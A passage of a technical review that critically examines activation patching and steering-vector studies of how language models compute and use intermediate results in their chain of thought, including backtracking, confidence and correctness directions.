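Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did measure the rate without a swap. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe, rewarding correct moves. The game is simple enough for a computer to work out the best moves on every possible board. After training, their strongest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, found a best move on about 76% of test boards, up from 8%.

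They built 100 pairs of boards that were identical except for where one of the opponent's pieces stood. The same player was to move on both boards, but each board had a different single best move. They ran the model on one board, the receiver, and replaced the residual stream at the position of the answer with the activations from the other board, the donor.

| Run | Result in 100 pairs |
|---|---|
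| No swap | Receiver's best move in 72, donor's in 10 |
| Swap at layer 25 of 28 | Donor's best move in 66 |
| Swap at layer 13, 17 or 21 | Behaviour unchanged |
| Swap at layer 25 from an unrelated board | 12 |

The difference between 66 and 12 is far too large to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴). Nagar and Tan conclude that the late layers turn the board into a move, and that the model therefore doesn't produce its answer in the middle layers, which reinforcement learning had reorganised most.

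### A decision or its readout

The first conclusion could mean that the model works out its move in the late layers, or only that a finished move is present there. Only three layers remain by layer 25, and swapping the final position after the last layer would copy the donor's answer by definition. If the donor boards are as hard as the receivers, the model would play the best move in about 72 of 100 ordinary runs on them. A swap that only copied the donor's answer would score about 72, not much more than the 66 that Nagar and Tan observed.

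Layers 13, 17 and 21 may still play a part in choosing the move, even though the swaps there failed. Nagar and Tan changed activations only at the answer position, so later layers could still read the original activations at the tokens that describe the board. The model may work out the best move at those tokens in the middle layers and copy it to the answer position after layer 21, or it may work out the move at the answer position itself, between layers 21 and 25. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because both predict the donor's best move.

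The control with an unrelated board is harder to interpret. The main text says the swap changed the prediction in 12 cases, while the appendix says the model predicted the unrelated board's own move in 12 cases. Either result would be odd if layer 25 held a finished decision, because that decision should transfer from any board. Perhaps the last three layers still check the move against the receiver's board, where the unrelated board's best square may be occupied. If so, the control is some of the best evidence in the study that layer 25 is more than a readout.

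To locate the reasoning, researchers would have to swap something smaller than the whole decision. For example, they could try to transfer only the information that the opponent threatens to complete the top row, and predict that the model will choose a move that is best on neither original board. They would also have to make swaps at the tokens that describe the board.

Nagar and Tan claim more broadly that training taught the model to exploit cues in the prompt rather than to reason about the game. This claim doesn't depend on the swaps. Part of the evidence for it is that when they rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time.

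### Copying a conclusion that is already written

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) swapped activations within the written reasoning of three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the full R1's reasoning. A typical question was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", paired with the same question about a hexagon. After the model had written its reasoning for both questions, Zhang and colleagues aligned the endings and swapped the residual stream one token at a time.

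At the token that decided the answer, the swap raised the normalised logit difference to about 0.5 at most, where 1 would be a full switch. The paper describes this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but simply disrupting the model can produce the same score, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

In the middle layers, swapping the reasoning token gradually lost its effect, while swapping the last tokens before the answer gained one. Zhang and colleagues had already found attention heads in roughly these layers (8 to 16 in the model based on Llama 8B) that attend heavily to the reasoning while the model writes its answer. Together, these results are good evidence that information moves from the reasoning to the answer in these layers.

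However, the swapped token came from a sentence that already stated the conclusion. The experiment therefore shows where the model copies a written conclusion into its answer, not where it worked out that a pentagon has five sides. The effect was stronger when the number appeared in the same format in the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the matching format triggers induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

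### An intermediate result in latent steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a clearer case of an intermediate result in use. They studied CODI, a method that trains a model to replace its written reasoning with a fixed number of vectors, called latent steps. Their model was tiny, with three layers and six latent steps. Given three numbers, it had to compute

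s = x₁x₂ + 1

answer = s·x₃ + 1

Both results are remainders after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, s is 13 and the answer is 27. For 5, 4 and 2, s is 21 and the answer is 43. Liang and Pan swapped activations between problems like these, which have the same x₃ but different values of s.

At the first latent step, the swap changed the answer in 97.5% of cases, but to the donor's answer in only 80.1%. At the second step, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. Counting every changed answer as a success would have hidden that about a fifth of the swaps produced an unpredicted answer, neither the original nor the donor's.

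Because the two problems share x₃, transferring s and transferring the finished answer would have the same result. Another of their experiments distinguishes the two by changing x₃ in the prompt and then restoring the latent steps from the original run. If those steps had contained the finished answer, restoring them should have brought back the original answer, but it never did. Restoring the activation at the answer position after the second layer brought it back every time. So the latent steps appear to carry s, which the model combines with x₃ only when it answers. The tic-tac-toe study has no comparable test.

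Liang and Pan also blocked the answer position from reading the latent steps and the markers around them, except for one position at a time. This identified different positions from the swaps:

| Position | Swap gives donor's answer | Accuracy when the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
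| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the opening marker has the largest effect, even though the model can barely use the marker alone to produce its answer. Presumably the later steps take s from the marker. Swapping step 5 has almost no effect, although that step alone is enough for nearly half of the correct answers. The simplest explanation is that the earlier steps still hold the original value and serve as backups.

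This step-by-step account holds only for short problems. With four or more updates in a row, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the latent steps. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, accuracy fell sharply, and on long problems they could no longer read even the last intermediate result.

They explain the difference by how much information the model has to retain. If x₃ is 10, then s·x₃ has only five possible remainders when divided by 50, so most of the information about s no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information this way. When the divisor is prime, none of them do, so the model has to retain the whole history.

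### When a model works out its sub-answers

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) asks the same question about models that write out their steps. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". From three examples, the model learns to restate the equations, write "B = 5", substitute it and finish with "A = 6".

They first trained probes to read the values of A and B at every token and layer. While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the problem, the best probe identified B correctly in 50.5% of cases and A in only 17.9%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Once the model was writing its steps, probes could read both values perfectly. Eight other models showed a similar pattern, although the best probe's accuracy for B before writing began ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. The models had apparently not computed the final answer in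 advance, but they may often have had a good estimate of B.

Kudo and colleagues then swapped activations between problems, one equation and four layers at a time, without changing the written text. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the value of B, swapping the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in its own reasoning often made it write the value from the other problem, but swapping them for the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. The model seems to take each value from the most recent place where it has written what it needs. In most models outside the Qwen family, the original problem also had a weak influence.

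They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. The swaps support this well for the value of B, but swapping a whole equation can't show whether the model used the numbers to be added or a sum it had already computed.

The results for the final answer are less convincing, because Kudo and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if it produced the donor's final answer. In one of their examples, the receiver is "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", with the answer 6, and the donor is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", with the answer 7. Transferring only the donor's B should make the model compute 2 + 6 and answer 8. That answer would count as a failure, although it would be the best evidence that the model had used the swapped value. The original problem may therefore affect the final answer more than their scores suggest.

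### When the test changes what it measures

These experiments assume that a model treats a swapped or edited value as it would treat its own. *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), found a case where this assumption fails.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 addition problems with three-digit numbers. For 204 + 443, the reasoning contains the line "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647". They changed the second "604" to "404". If the model uses that number, it should continue with "444".

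It did so in only 21.1% of cases, and the average across the five steps tested was 39.3%. Kang and colleagues also swapped the number's activation inside the model instead of editing the text. Swaps in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted sum, while swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original one. The text edits alone would usually suggest that the model mostly ignores its written reasoning and justifies an answer it has reached in some other way.

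Late swaps fail because information about the number has already reached the tokens that follow. Kang and colleagues propose that early swaps fail because the first few layers detect that the number doesn't fit the surrounding text, and later layers avoid using it. An activation inserted at layer 5 or later comes from a run in which the number did fit, so it carries no sign of a mismatch.

They tested this explanation by controlling the model's attention pattern, which determines how much information each token receives from each earlier one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions with no errors and imposed them on the runs with the altered number. As a control, they imposed patterns from 20 additions that contained an altered number.

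| Change to the reasoning | Model writes the predicted sum |
|---|---|
| Second "604" altered, attention free | 21.1% |
| Second "604" altered, attention from normal runs | 73.3% |
| Second "604" altered, attention from altered runs | 14.7% |
| First "604" altered, attention free | 9.4% |
| Both altered, attention free | 100% |

The control shows that freezing attention isn't enough to produce the effect. With attention fixed to its values from a normal run, the model usually follows the altered number, but it reads from somewhere else when attention can change. The edit therefore reduced the model's dependence on the number, which it was meant to measure.

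Backup attention heads do much the same job as the heads they replace, so the output hardly changes. Here a single wrong digit is enough to cause the switch, which affects whether the written reasoning explains the answer.

Kang and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's mechanism. One could also say that the mechanism stays the same and includes a check. The model compares the two copies of the number, uses them if they agree, and otherwise goes back to something earlier, probably the numbers in the question. The edit would then only have revealed what the model does when the copies disagree. Under either description, an experimenter who alters one copy will underestimate how much the model normally relies on what it has written, because the copies almost always agree in ordinary runs.

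The 100% result is probably the most useful. When both copies are altered, the model follows the written reasoning every time, even though that reasoning still contradicts the original question. This is hard to explain if the model already has the right intermediate sum and the text doesn't affect its answer. The frozen-attention result needs more caution because it combines an altered number with attention from an error-free run, and that combination may never occur naturally.

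Kang and colleagues also let the model continue writing after an error, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right total by a route that looks more like rationalisation than correction. In one of these, it rewrote 252 + 175 as "252 + 500 - 325", which includes the wrong 500 but still equals 427.

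A common test of written reasoning inserts an error and checks whether the final answer changes. This test cannot distinguish a model that corrects the error from one that ignores its reasoning. Even a correction is ambiguous, because the model may have recalculated the step or detected a conflict with an answer it already had.

The study covers one easy task, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite for invented facts, where editing the text changed the answer more often than patching did. The model can't work out an invented fact again from general knowledge, so it has less information to use when a written step looks wrong.

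Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar difference between easy and hard tasks. They altered one step of the reasoning, removed the steps after it and had the model continue from there. In three model families, the altered step affected the continuation more when the task was hard for the model. They conclude that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning, which would make that reasoning useless for monitoring.

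But GPT-OSS-20B also appeared to ignore its reasoning until Kang and colleagues altered both copies of the number. On easy tasks, a model that seems to ignore its reasoning may be rejecting only the altered step. Altering every copy of a value consistently, or swapping its activation in the middle layers, would help to show which is happening.

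## Adding vectors that change how a model reasons

Swapping activations can carry a particular value, such as B = 6, from one problem to another. A steering vector is the same for every problem, so it can't supply an intermediate result. It may still change how a model reasons, such as how often it tests an example or switches approaches.

Such a vector might change the model's wording, behaviour or accuracy, and one can change without the others. For example, a model can write "Wait" and then continue with the same approach, or try a new approach that is no better.

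### Making a backtracking vector

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often abandon an approach partway and try another. Researchers call this backtracking. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made vectors for backtracking and three other habits in distilled DeepSeek R1 models:

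1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability, and the distilled models reasoned about them.
2. GPT-4o divided the reasoning into passages and gave each one a label: restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. In a riddle about something with cities but no houses, it labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking.
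3. For each label and layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the passages with that label and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, where the model settles what kind of passage comes next.
4. They rescaled the result to the length of the average activation at that layer.
5. They chose the layer where the vector seemed to matter most.
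6. While the model worked on new tasks, they added the vector to the residual stream at that layer, or subtracted it.

The third step gives

u = mean h over passages with the label − mean h over the whole dataset

For the fifth step, they estimated how much adding u just before a labelled passage would change the model's prediction of the next token. Trying this out for every passage and layer would take many runs, so they used the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in h:

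estimated change ≈ u · g

Venhoff and colleagues ignored early layers in which u mostly resembled the embeddings of individual words. Using this method, they chose layer 12 for all four habits in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, layers 15 to 18 in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and layers 24 to 29 in the Qwen model with 14 billion. They did not test steering for making deductions or restating the task, since ordinary models do these about as much as reasoning models.

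Venhoff and colleagues tested each vector on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing produced more of each behaviour, and subtracting them produced less. The researchers show the sizes of these changes only in a chart, and they don't report whether the answers became more or less accurate. More of a behaviour may not improve an answer. In one example, they added the vector for recalling knowledge while the model worked on a question about drawing two hearts from a pack of cards, and the model listed all four suits by name, which doesn't help to solve the problem.

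These results show that the vectors change the output. Venhoff and colleagues also conclude that the behaviours have distinct mechanisms, partly because most of the vectors point in different directions. But different kinds of sentence use different words, so their average activations would differ even if a single process produced them all. GPT-4o also provided the labels used both to define the vectors and to measure their success, so a vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could score well.

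### One vector, two models

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of the backtracking vector by comparing the distilled Llama model with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained on R1's reasoning.

They changed the recipe in two ways. They took activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so that the vector could capture what leads up to backtracking. They also ran the distilled model's reasoning through the base model and computed a second vector from the resulting activations.

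The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. At layer 10, the base model's vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect in the base model. The two models differ only in their later training, so the vectors' effect depends on that training, and the name "backtracking vector" describes only what they do in the distilled model.

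Ward and colleagues infer that training on reasoning repurposed a direction that already existed. They suggest that this direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that only the distilled model has learned to respond to it by changing its approach. This is plausible, but their measure counted only "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed any doubt the base model expressed in other words.

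They compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions:

- adding the model's average activation
- adding random Gaussian noise
- amplifying the current activation by adding a multiple of it to itself
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for the opening sentences that set up a problem

The backtracking vector increased the use of "Wait" far more than any of these. However, random noise also made the model write "Wait" noticeably more often, and the text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues don't explain this. The noise may make later layers respond as if the preceding text contained a mistake, much as an altered number seemed to do in GPT-OSS-20B. Tests of a backtracking vector therefore need a noise control.

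Ward and colleagues also checked whether the vector simply promotes the word "Wait". They multiplied it by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens it would promote if it reached the output directly. The layer 10 vector from the base model didn't promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, yet they steered less well. So the layer 10 vector probably acts on something that later layers process further.

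It is less clear that the distilled model normally backtracks because of this direction. The direction was active much of the time in ordinary text. Ward and colleagues found that it was sometimes active when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive when it did. They think it may be one of several signals that the model combines. Their experiments give good evidence that adding the vector changes the output, and partial evidence that the direction contributes to normal backtracking. The researchers did not test whether knowing this improves control.

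### Starting a chain of thought with one push

Backtracking vectors change reasoning that the model would have written anyway. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead made models start reasoning when the prompt asked only for the answer.

They took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K and compared a direct prompt with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. A sparse autoencoder split the activation at the first generated token into features. They ranked the features by how much they differed between the prompts, tried the top candidates one at a time, and kept those that helped. On test questions, they raised the chosen features at the first generated token only, in a single layer. If aₖ is the strength of feature k before the autoencoder's activation function, the intervention is

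aₖ → aₖ + α · (average size of aₖ)

h → h + (reconstruction with the raised feature − ordinary reconstruction)

Taking the difference of two reconstructions keeps most of the autoencoder's own errors out of the model.

| Model | Features raised | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
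| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

These are accuracies on GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising a randomly chosen feature gave only 26.1% on average, so the gain doesn't come from simply disturbing the activations. The steered answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 for the step-by-step prompt.

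The step-by-step prompt might have done better with a higher token limit, at least in Qwen3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, which suggests that a limit cut them off. Its answers on GSM8K averaged 421 tokens, so the limit may have cut off some of those too.

Steering a model at a single step can have a lasting effect because each new token depends on the text the model has already generated. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 without steering, but steering made "Let", a common opening for an explanation, the most probable. Once "Let" is in the text, an explanation is the likely continuation. Consistent with this, raising the single feature after the first step had little effect.

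The feature may do little more than choose an opening word. An obvious test would be to begin the answer with "Let" and leave the activations unchanged, but He and colleagues don't report one. They did show that the feature doesn't simply track the style of step-by-step text. A prompt that asked for words such as "First" and "Therefore" but forbade any calculation activated the feature less than the direct prompt did.

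To test whether step-by-step prompts normally work through such features, they suppressed the top 25 in Qwen3 4B throughout the run. Accuracy on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed about the same length. This suggests that the features are necessary for good reasoning and not just for writing at length. But the random control tested only raising a feature, not suppressing any. Suppressing 25 random features of similar strength might also have impaired the model, especially since the suppression began while it was still reading the question.

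Evidence from unaltered runs is weaker. On 200 GSM8K questions, the Llama 3.1 8B feature was more active with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one, but the correlation was only 0.14. Its peak over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which suggests that it was close to zero in most step-by-step runs. If so, the prompt must usually produce reasoning through some other mechanism. The choice of features also depended on the data. The overlap He and colleagues report implies that the top 25 features from GSM8K and the top 25 from GPQA shared only five.

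The feature seems to control whether the model reasons, not how well. Its activity barely correlated with whether the answer was correct (−0.02 under the step-by-step prompt), and steering usually added little when the prompt already asked for steps. Accuracy rises on GSM8K because writing out the steps helps on these problems.

He et al. thus have strong evidence that the features change the output, but mixed evidence that reasoning normally starts this way. Steering with the features was more accurate than steering with a plain average-difference vector, narrowly in Llama 3.1 8B (73.3% vs. 68.4%) and by a wide margin in Gemma 3 4B (74.0% vs. 16.2%). The autoencoder is therefore useful for finding vectors, but asking for step-by-step reasoning was still more accurate in five of the six models, so the results don't show that understanding the mechanism improved control.

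### Vectors from right answers and from types of question

Other researchers have made vectors from whole tasks. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared a model's activations on problems it had solved with those on wrong answers or random strings of letters. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most, then added that vector to the activations in the middle layer.

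In Mistral 7B, this improved accuracy on GSM8K. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The unaltered model answered 2.5. The steered model added the clause "which is 1 bolt of white fiber" and reached the right answer, 3.

The gain came at a negative strength, but this may not mean that the vector pushed the model away from successful reasoning, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A bigger concern is that the best setting may be partly luck, since Højer and colleagues tried strengths from −3 to 3 and accuracy rose and fell unevenly across that range. A vector from a simple deduction task improved accuracy on GSM8K by almost as much. Højer and colleagues take this to mean that the vectors capture something common to reasoning tasks. But the vectors come from a contrast with random letters, so they could also capture something as general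 as reading normal text.

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed a vector by subtracting a model's average activations on recall questions, such as naming a capital city, from its average activations on reasoning questions, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along this vector's direction correlated with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needs (rank correlation 0.84). In four models, adding the vector improved performance on reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved performance on recall questions.

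Hong and colleagues chose the vector's sign by the type of question and tuned its strength on validation data, so their method isn't a single setting that improves answers in general. Both studies support the claim that adding a vector can change a model's answers, here for the better, but neither traces the steps by which it does so. A direction that separates two kinds of question may not be what switches the model between two ways of answering them.

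### Confidence and the decision to stop

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it five to nine times on average, depending on the model.

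The researchers suspected that a model stops when it is confident enough. After each proposed answer, they added an unfinished sentence about the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, and read the rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence vector. For comparison, they made a commitment vector from the difference in activations between final answers, after which the model stopped, and earlier proposed answers.

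| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence vector | Commitment vector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a backtracking word next, vector added | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Chance of a backtracking word next, vector subtracted | +0.42 | +0.40 |
| Stated confidence, vector added | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Stated confidence, vector subtracted | −3.3 | −0.6 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as a vector made for that purpose, while the commitment vector had little effect on stated confidence. This is a harder test than Venhoff and colleagues set, because the confidence vector was made without examples of backtracking. The result somewhat supports the idea that the model's confidence normally influences whether it carries on.

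Cheng and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the vector only separates late proposals from early ones, which could happen because confidence tends to rise during a run. When they matched the high and low ratings by position, which removed 83% of the difference in position, the vector kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

Yet the confidence and commitment vectors are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers around the confidence vector's best site. So at least two very different directions can control the same behaviour. As with Hewitt's vectors, controlling a behaviour well with a vector doesn't show which direction the model normally uses.

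### Steering against writing a sentence

Cheng and colleagues compared the confidence vector with simply editing the text. To make a model stop, they took proposals that it had followed with a word such as "Wait". They replaced the proposal with a confident sentence, appended such a sentence, or added the vector at the proposal's last token. To make a model carry on, they took proposals after which it had stopped, and used uncertain sentences or subtracted the vector. The changes for Qwen 3 32B, in percentage points, were:

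| Intervention | Reasoning ends soon after | Next word signals backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +6.6 | +0.9 |
| Append a confident sentence | +27.3 | −13.9 |
| Add the confidence vector | +15.6 | −70.3 |
| Replace with an uncertain sentence | −15.8 | +31.6 |
| Append an uncertain sentence | −4.6 | +11.9 |
| Subtract the confidence vector | −27.8 | +55.3 |

"Soon" means within 128 tokens in the first three rows and 256 in the others. In all three models, subtracting the vector kept the model reasoning more often than either way of inserting an uncertain sentence did. But appending a confident sentence worked best for making a model stop. Much of that effect came from adding any further proposal, since a neutral sentence raised the share of runs that ended soon by 18.2 percentage points.

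The two columns also show that the vector changed the model's wording more than its behaviour. Adding the vector cut the chance of a backtracking word by 70 points, but raised the share of runs that ended soon afterwards by only 16 points. In many runs the model evidently left out the "Wait" and kept reasoning. An experimenter who measured only the next word would greatly overestimate how much the vector affects whether the model stops.

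Steering every later token had a clearer effect on behaviour than steering just one. When Cheng and colleagues steered every token from an earlier proposal onwards, adding the vector shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer further proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the response by 2,511 tokens and led to nearly five more. Accuracy hardly changed, but they had chosen the steering strengths partly to keep it steady.

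They also steered from the start of the response, at a low strength to avoid garbled text. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, Olmo 3 32B dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with 30 problems and four attempts at each, that is a difference of about six answers. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens shortened responses less, but it recovered most of the average accuracy loss in Olmo 3 and part of it in the distilled R1 model. Qwen 3 became slightly more accurate than without steering. Early confidence may stop a model from reconsidering a wrong step.

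So the vector can make reasoning shorter without making it better. Stopping earlier has little effect on accuracy when the model is only confirming an answer it would give anyway.

Models seem to differ in whether they normally stop because of this direction. In unaltered runs, activity along it was correlated with stopping in Qwen 3 (0.64) and Olmo 3 (0.49), but not in the distilled R1 model (0.00), even though the vector steered that model well. Models also sometimes gave up and settled for an answer without expressing confidence in it. Cheng and colleagues say that steering a model with the direction doesn't guarantee that the model naturally uses it to the same extent. They present the shorter responses as a proof of concept, which leaves open whether knowing about this direction gives better control than other ways of shortening responses.

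### Looking for a correctness vector

If a model's activations represent whether its reasoning is on the right track, shifting them in the direction that represents being on track might improve the reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with ChainSearch, an arithmetic game where the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target.

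Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. A player might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, then go back and try another route. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 gives 425. The model writes out every move, including each return to an earlier position. After each move, a computer can check whether the target is still reachable, which researchers usually can't do for reasoning in ordinary language.

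Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with only 3 million parameters, first on random games and then on more than 800,000 solved ones. It solved 71% of new games. They then looked in its activations for information about whether the current position could still reach the target and whether the final answer would be correct.

They trained probes and tested them on 16,114 games whose targets weren't in the probes' training data. The probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the game and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The late figure is less impressive because the model has written most of its solution by then.

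They made vectors in three ways: from the probes' weights, from average differences between correct and incorrect runs, and by gradient descent to make a correct final answer more likely. None consistently improved the model's play. In the main test on attention heads, with 256 games per setting, a vector from gradient descent did best, gaining five games and losing three, followed by an average difference, which gained five and lost four. Steering all the heads with the probe's vector gained three games and lost seven. Reversing the vector didn't reliably help, and steering at more points mostly lost more games.

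The vectors changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, but the experiments give no evidence that the vectors act through a process that makes the answers correct. Being able to read correctness from the activations also did not lead to better control.

The evidence against large gains is stronger than the evidence against small ones. Nwadike and colleagues used the large test set only for the probes and tested each steering setting on 256 or 512 games. An improvement of one percentage point would mean two or three more wins in 256 games, too few to notice. They also compared steering strengths on only 16 validation games per setting, so they may have missed the best ones. A tiny model trained on one game may also have fewer ways to reason than a large language model.

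There is also reason to expect a fixed correctness vector to fail, because the right move depends on the numbers and no single vector can specify what to multiply. Adding a vector for "the target is still reachable" might even do harm when the target is out of reach and the model needs to go back.

A vector could still improve answers indirectly by changing the model's habits. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which reducing excessive reflection made models more accurate. They argue that if such gains exist, training a vector directly for correct answers should produce them. But they trained each vector to make the right final answer more probable after solution steps the model had already written, so the training couldn't favor vectors that lead the model to write better steps.

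## Interventions that fail although the information can be read

Nwadike and colleagues could often read from their model's activations whether it would win a game, but they couldn't use this to make it win more often. Researchers have found the same gap between reading and controlling in other tasks. These failures are evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because changing information it uses should change what it does. But an intervention can also fail because the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

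### Reading whether a loss is final

People tend to gamble more after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less once they have made the loss final by selling. Economists call this the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested for it in 25 language models. The models' bets depended on how the prompt described earlier gains and losses, but not in the way people's bets do.

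They then took 756 pairs of prompts, one describing an outcome as final and the other as still open, and computed the average difference between their layer 18 activations in Gemma 3 4B. On new pairs, the "final" prompt lay further along this direction 91.1% of the time. On prompts that asked for a bet, this fell to 80.6%.

To steer the model, they added or subtracted the direction at the last token of 648 prompts asking for a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. If the direction controlled risk-taking, adding it and subtracting it should have had opposite effects on the stakes. Adding it raised the average stake by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, but subtracting it also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

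As a positive control, to check that steering could produce an effect it ought to produce, they asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was final. Gemma said it was for 14.0% of the prompts without steering, 19.8% with the direction added and 12.0% with it subtracted. These changes go the right way but are small, and some of the prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake. This makes the result on bets hard to interpret, because if steering barely changes whether the model judges a loss to be final, the experiment hasn't tested whether that judgement affects the bets.

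Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks the meaning of the prompt but isn't connected to the choice of a number. Their argument that the steering wasn't too weak isn't convincing. They say the effect of a weak push should still have reversed when they changed its sign, but a push that is too weak in both directions would produce this kind of noise. They also changed activations only at the last token, so later layers could still read the original description of the loss at earlier tokens.

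The better evidence comes from runs without steering. Gemma staked 84 francs more for each standard deviation a prompt lay further along the direction, but this shrank to 5 francs after controlling for features of the prompts such as the subject and the amounts. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction hardly correlated with the difference in stakes (0.07). Gemma may well represent whether a loss is final without using this to decide how much to bet.

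### How decided a model is, and what it decides

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move around a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose at once between left, right, up and down. From the four probabilities, they calculated how decided it was:

decisiveness = 1 − H / log 4

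H is the entropy of the probabilities, so the score is 0 if all four moves are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. A non-linear probe on the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted this score with a rank correlation of 0.771. Some of that correlation comes from how long the model has been reasoning, since a baseline using only length reached 0.644.

They then tried to change the move by intervening on the same 12 tokens:

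| Intervention | Model switches to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of equal length | 3.6% |
| Transplant a few dimensions from another run | 0% |
| Transplant the whole activations from another run | 20.8% |

Editing the text worked much better. With an added sentence saying that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95.

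The gap between readout and steering is less striking than it looks, because the probe measures how decided the model is, while the steering vector is meant to change which move it chooses. A model can be equally sure of "left" or "right", so a good readout of decisiveness doesn't imply that there is a direction in the activations for either move.

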